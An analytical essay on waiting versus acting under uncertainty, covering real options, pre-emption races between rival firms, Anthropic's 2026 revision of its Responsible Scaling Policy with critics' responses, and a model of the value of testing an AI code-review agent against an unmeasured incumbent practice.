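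Averages are a good guide when someone faces many similar gambles and can offset losses in some with gains in others. That offsetting is impossible after a loss that ends the series. It is safer to set a limit on the chance of catastrophe first, then compare averages only among the options within it. The limit has to apply to waiting too, because waiting can also carry catastrophic risks. If no option is within the limit, comparing averages cannot settle the choice.

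The model also does not account for who gains and who loses, assumes that information is perfectly accurate when it arrives, and allows only one later decision. It leaves out competitors and doubt about how good the incumbent policy is, and these two omissions can change the advice.

### Rivals who may move first

According to *Real Options and Game Theory* (2002), a company's ability to wait before investing in a new product depends mainly on competitors, because a rival that invests first can reduce or eliminate the value of the company's opportunity. Companies seldom face a legal deadline for such investments.

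*Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a survey of this research, describes two simple ways to represent such competition. If the company expects rivals to take customers gradually, each month of delay has an extra cost, which works like a larger h. If a rival might arrive at any moment, the company risks a sudden loss, which works like a larger q. For example, if a rival has a 5% chance each month of taking the whole market, the laboratory should wait for research that will finish within a year, but not for research that takes longer. Both favour earlier investment. As the survey points out, neither explains why rivals enter when they do.

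The explanation comes from game theory. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) studied companies that watch each other and can adopt a technology at any time. In an invented example of their argument, two laboratories are preparing the same product, which research steadily improves. The first to launch gets a payoff of 4 if it launches today, plus 2 for each month it waits, up to 30 after 13 months. The second always gets 12.

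A laboratory with no competitor would wait the full 13 months. If there are two, and each expects the other to launch then, either can get almost 30 instead of 12 by launching a day earlier. Its rival can reason the same way and launch a day before that. The launch date keeps getting earlier until being first is worth no more than being second, which happens at four months, when both are worth 12. The laboratories lose nine months of research, and the first to launch gains nothing over the second. Economists call the race pre-emption and the equal result rent equalisation.

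Greater uncertainty normally strengthens the case for waiting. Mason and Weeds (2010), in *Investment, uncertainty and pre-emption*, show that the expected return a company without rivals requires before investing rises without limit as uncertainty grows. For a leader facing pre-emption, the required return has an upper limit, because its rival will invest as soon as leading is better than following.

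Competition does not always cause a rush. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if being first brings only a small advantage, both companies can wait until the date that is best for them jointly, because neither gains by moving earlier. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) describes companies competing for a patent. In one outcome, a company invests early and the other follows later. In another, both wait longer than a company with no rival would, because investing would start a race. Whether competition causes a rush therefore depends heavily on how much a laboratory gains by being first and whether its competitors respond to restraint with restraint.

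These models include only the companies' own profits. If a launch could injure outsiders, the lost months of research matter to them too. Pre-emption makes each laboratory lose more by holding back, and it makes the group more likely to act too soon. A laboratory can be right that it would lose by pausing alone, and the public can still be worse off because every laboratory reasons that way.

### Anthropic's change to its pause commitments

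Anthropic gave this kind of reason in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions, starting in September 2023, said the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied Anthropic would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time.

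Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the stricter safeguards are now in the second group. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

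Besides competition, another reason was that tests were inconclusive or slow. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) says that it had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it also lacked strong evidence that the risk was high. Larger laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. In the terms of the model, L was lower than Anthropic had assumed, because information about one model came too late for the decision on the next.

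The announcement also cites a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could build alone. It quotes a RAND report that says protecting a model's weights from the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the revision, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy put enormous pressure on the company's risk assessments. If staff had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have had to stop or slow down, at great cost and with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky does not think anyone reached an unreasonable conclusion, but felt pressure to decide that models lacked dangerous abilities. A strict promise to pause can therefore make the assessments that are supposed to trigger the pause less reliable.

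Karnofsky also rejects the idea that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would prefer a joint halt to a race but nobody wants to stop first. Karnofsky believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If so, setting an example will not slow them, but a binding rule still might, since it can restrain a company that would rather race.

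Williams and Freund point out in their GovAI analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that the old promise was never unconditional, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if others did not match them. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. The default has therefore changed from pausing to continuing, which favours going ahead when evidence about competitors is missing or ambiguous.

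Williams and Freund worry that this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, because it would have cost the company money. Governments are unlikely to be as alarmed if Anthropic publishes a report in which it admits that the risk is high and then justifies deployment. Williams and Freund were less troubled than some critics because they had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also think that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation.

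Others object to the broken expectation itself. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, treats the change as a question of trust, because one of the commitments Anthropic abandoned was not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that Chris Painter, a director of the evaluation organisation METR, called the change understandable but feared a "frog-boiling" effect. Without a fixed line, a company can justify each small increase in risk and never reach a point where it has to stop.

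Under Version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a model that could greatly accelerate research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it had contained the risk or no longer had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it would delay until it had matched them.

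Both conditions are hard to meet. If there are five competitors and each independently has an 80% chance of adequate safeguards, there is only a 33% chance that all of them do. The policy concedes that Anthropic will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. As for the first condition, Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A lead that short would pay for only a short delay. (Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February. Anthropic lists version 3.4, in force since July, as the current one.)

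The six-week training delay that Amodei announced at the same time was a small test of the argument. Anthropic moved the start of training from November to January without waiting for its rivals to delay too, and said it would extend the delay if its safety work was not far enough along. If Anthropic leads by three months, the delay would use up half of its lead. So a company can hold back alone to some extent, even though Amodei still describes a halt or pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

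Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the company, but the rise is weak evidence that restraint costs a company little. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unconfirmed rumours of a breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated over the preceding weekend, and these may also have moved the share price.

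Critics think Anthropic has room to slow down more than it has. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and understood Amodei to be proposing to slow to about 50. After reading that Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models for AI research, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the 50 to 85. Whether that is fair depends on what Anthropic would lose by being overtaken. If a laboratory that falls behind can still deploy its model later, it has lost revenue and influence but kept its options. The risk of being overtaken is a much stronger reason for speed when the first to succeed could shut everyone else out.

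### When nobody knows how good the incumbent policy is

The deployment example assumes that the incumbent policy has a known value of zero, but real organisations often know little about how well their current practices work. A laboratory whose engineers review all its code has a record of the faults they caught, but it will not learn about many of the faults they missed until something breaks.

Trying the agent can help the laboratory estimate what share of serious faults its engineers catch. Suppose the agent and the engineers review the same changes, and the agent finds 60 serious faults, of which the engineers found only 35. If those 60 are a fair sample of all serious faults, the engineers are probably catching about 58% of them. The laboratory learns this even if it never uses the agent again.

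*Exploration Is Not What It Seeks* (Zeyu He, 2025) models this effect. A decision-maker has an incumbent option worth μ₀ + ε, where μ₀ is known and ε is an unknown amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The alternative is worth μ₁ on average, which is less than μ₀, so a decision-maker who learns nothing more will keep the incumbent. Exploring the alternative has a cost but reveals the true value of both options.

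The model divides the benefit of exploring into two parts. The "switching value" comes from learning that the alternative is better than expected. The "catalytic value" comes from learning about the incumbent option, and exists even if the value of the alternative was never in doubt. With Δ for the gap μ₀ − μ₁, and normally distributed uncertainty, the catalytic value is

σ × φ(Δ/σ) − Δ × Φ(−Δ/σ)

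where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it.

To apply this to code review, suppose that the laboratory expects its engineers to catch 70 of every 100 serious faults and knows that the agent catches exactly 60. With 100 faults a week, the formula gives these results:

| Uncertainty about the engineers (standard deviation) | Chance that the agent is really better | Catalytic value, in faults per week |
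|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.8 |
| 20 | 31% | 4.0 |

A comparison is nearly worthless to a laboratory that has measured its engineers well. But if the standard deviation is 10, the comparison helps catch about 42 more faults over 50 weeks, even though the agent looked worse from the start and there was nothing new to learn about it.

In the model, knowledge of the incumbent option is useful only because it sometimes leads the decision-maker to abandon that option, so the value of that knowledge disappears as the chance of switching does. He therefore overstates this result when he describes it as exploration that can be worthwhile even when the decision-maker is very unlikely to switch. In the paper's limiting case, where uncertainty about the incumbent option is extreme, the chance of switching approaches one half.

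The division into two parts is also somewhat arbitrary, and the decision depends only on their total. If the laboratory is as unsure about the agent as about the engineers, with a standard deviation of 10 for each, exploring is worth 2.0 faults a week. In the formula, 0.8 of that comes from learning about the engineers and 1.2 from learning about the agent, but starting with the agent would reverse those figures.

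A more practical objection is that the model assumes people can learn about the incumbent option only by comparing it with an alternative. A laboratory could insert known faults into its code and count how many the engineers catch. This would usually be cheaper than a trial of the agent, and it would risk nothing if the laboratory removed the faults before release. He's model predicts that people who receive precise information about their present situation will explore less. That is sensible if the news is good, but bad news would give the laboratory a new reason to try the agent.

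Risk aversion favors exploration here, although people usually associate it with keeping things as they are. According to He, a risk-averse decision-maker gains more from exploring an uncertain incumbent option, because exploring offers a way out if that option turns out to be bad. A familiar policy can seem safe even when nobody has ever measured its results.

### Signs of each feature

Few of the quantities in the model have reliable estimates, but people can often tell whether a case favors caution before they know the numbers.

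| Feature | Error it makes costly | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Useful information will arrive without deployment | Acting too soon | A study has a completion date, and its sponsors have said which result would change the decision |
| Only use can provide the information | Holding back too long | Earlier tests failed to predict what happened once people used similar systems |
| Deployment is hard to undo | Acting too soon | The weights are public, the old staff have left, or nobody has rehearsed going back |
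| A pause is hard to end | Holding back too long | The pause has no condition for lifting it, or nobody who can lift it wants to |
| The incumbent policy does steady harm | Holding back too long | Records of deaths, faults or delays under present practice show no improvement |
| Rivals are ready to move first | Holding back too long for one laboratory; acting too soon for the group | Leads last weeks or months, and rivals kept going during earlier pauses |
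| Nobody has measured the incumbent policy | Holding back too long | The people in charge cannot give its error rate |
| A catastrophic loss is possible | Acting too soon, or holding back too long if the incumbent policy carries the risk | There is a plausible route to a loss that no backup, insurance or later success could repair |
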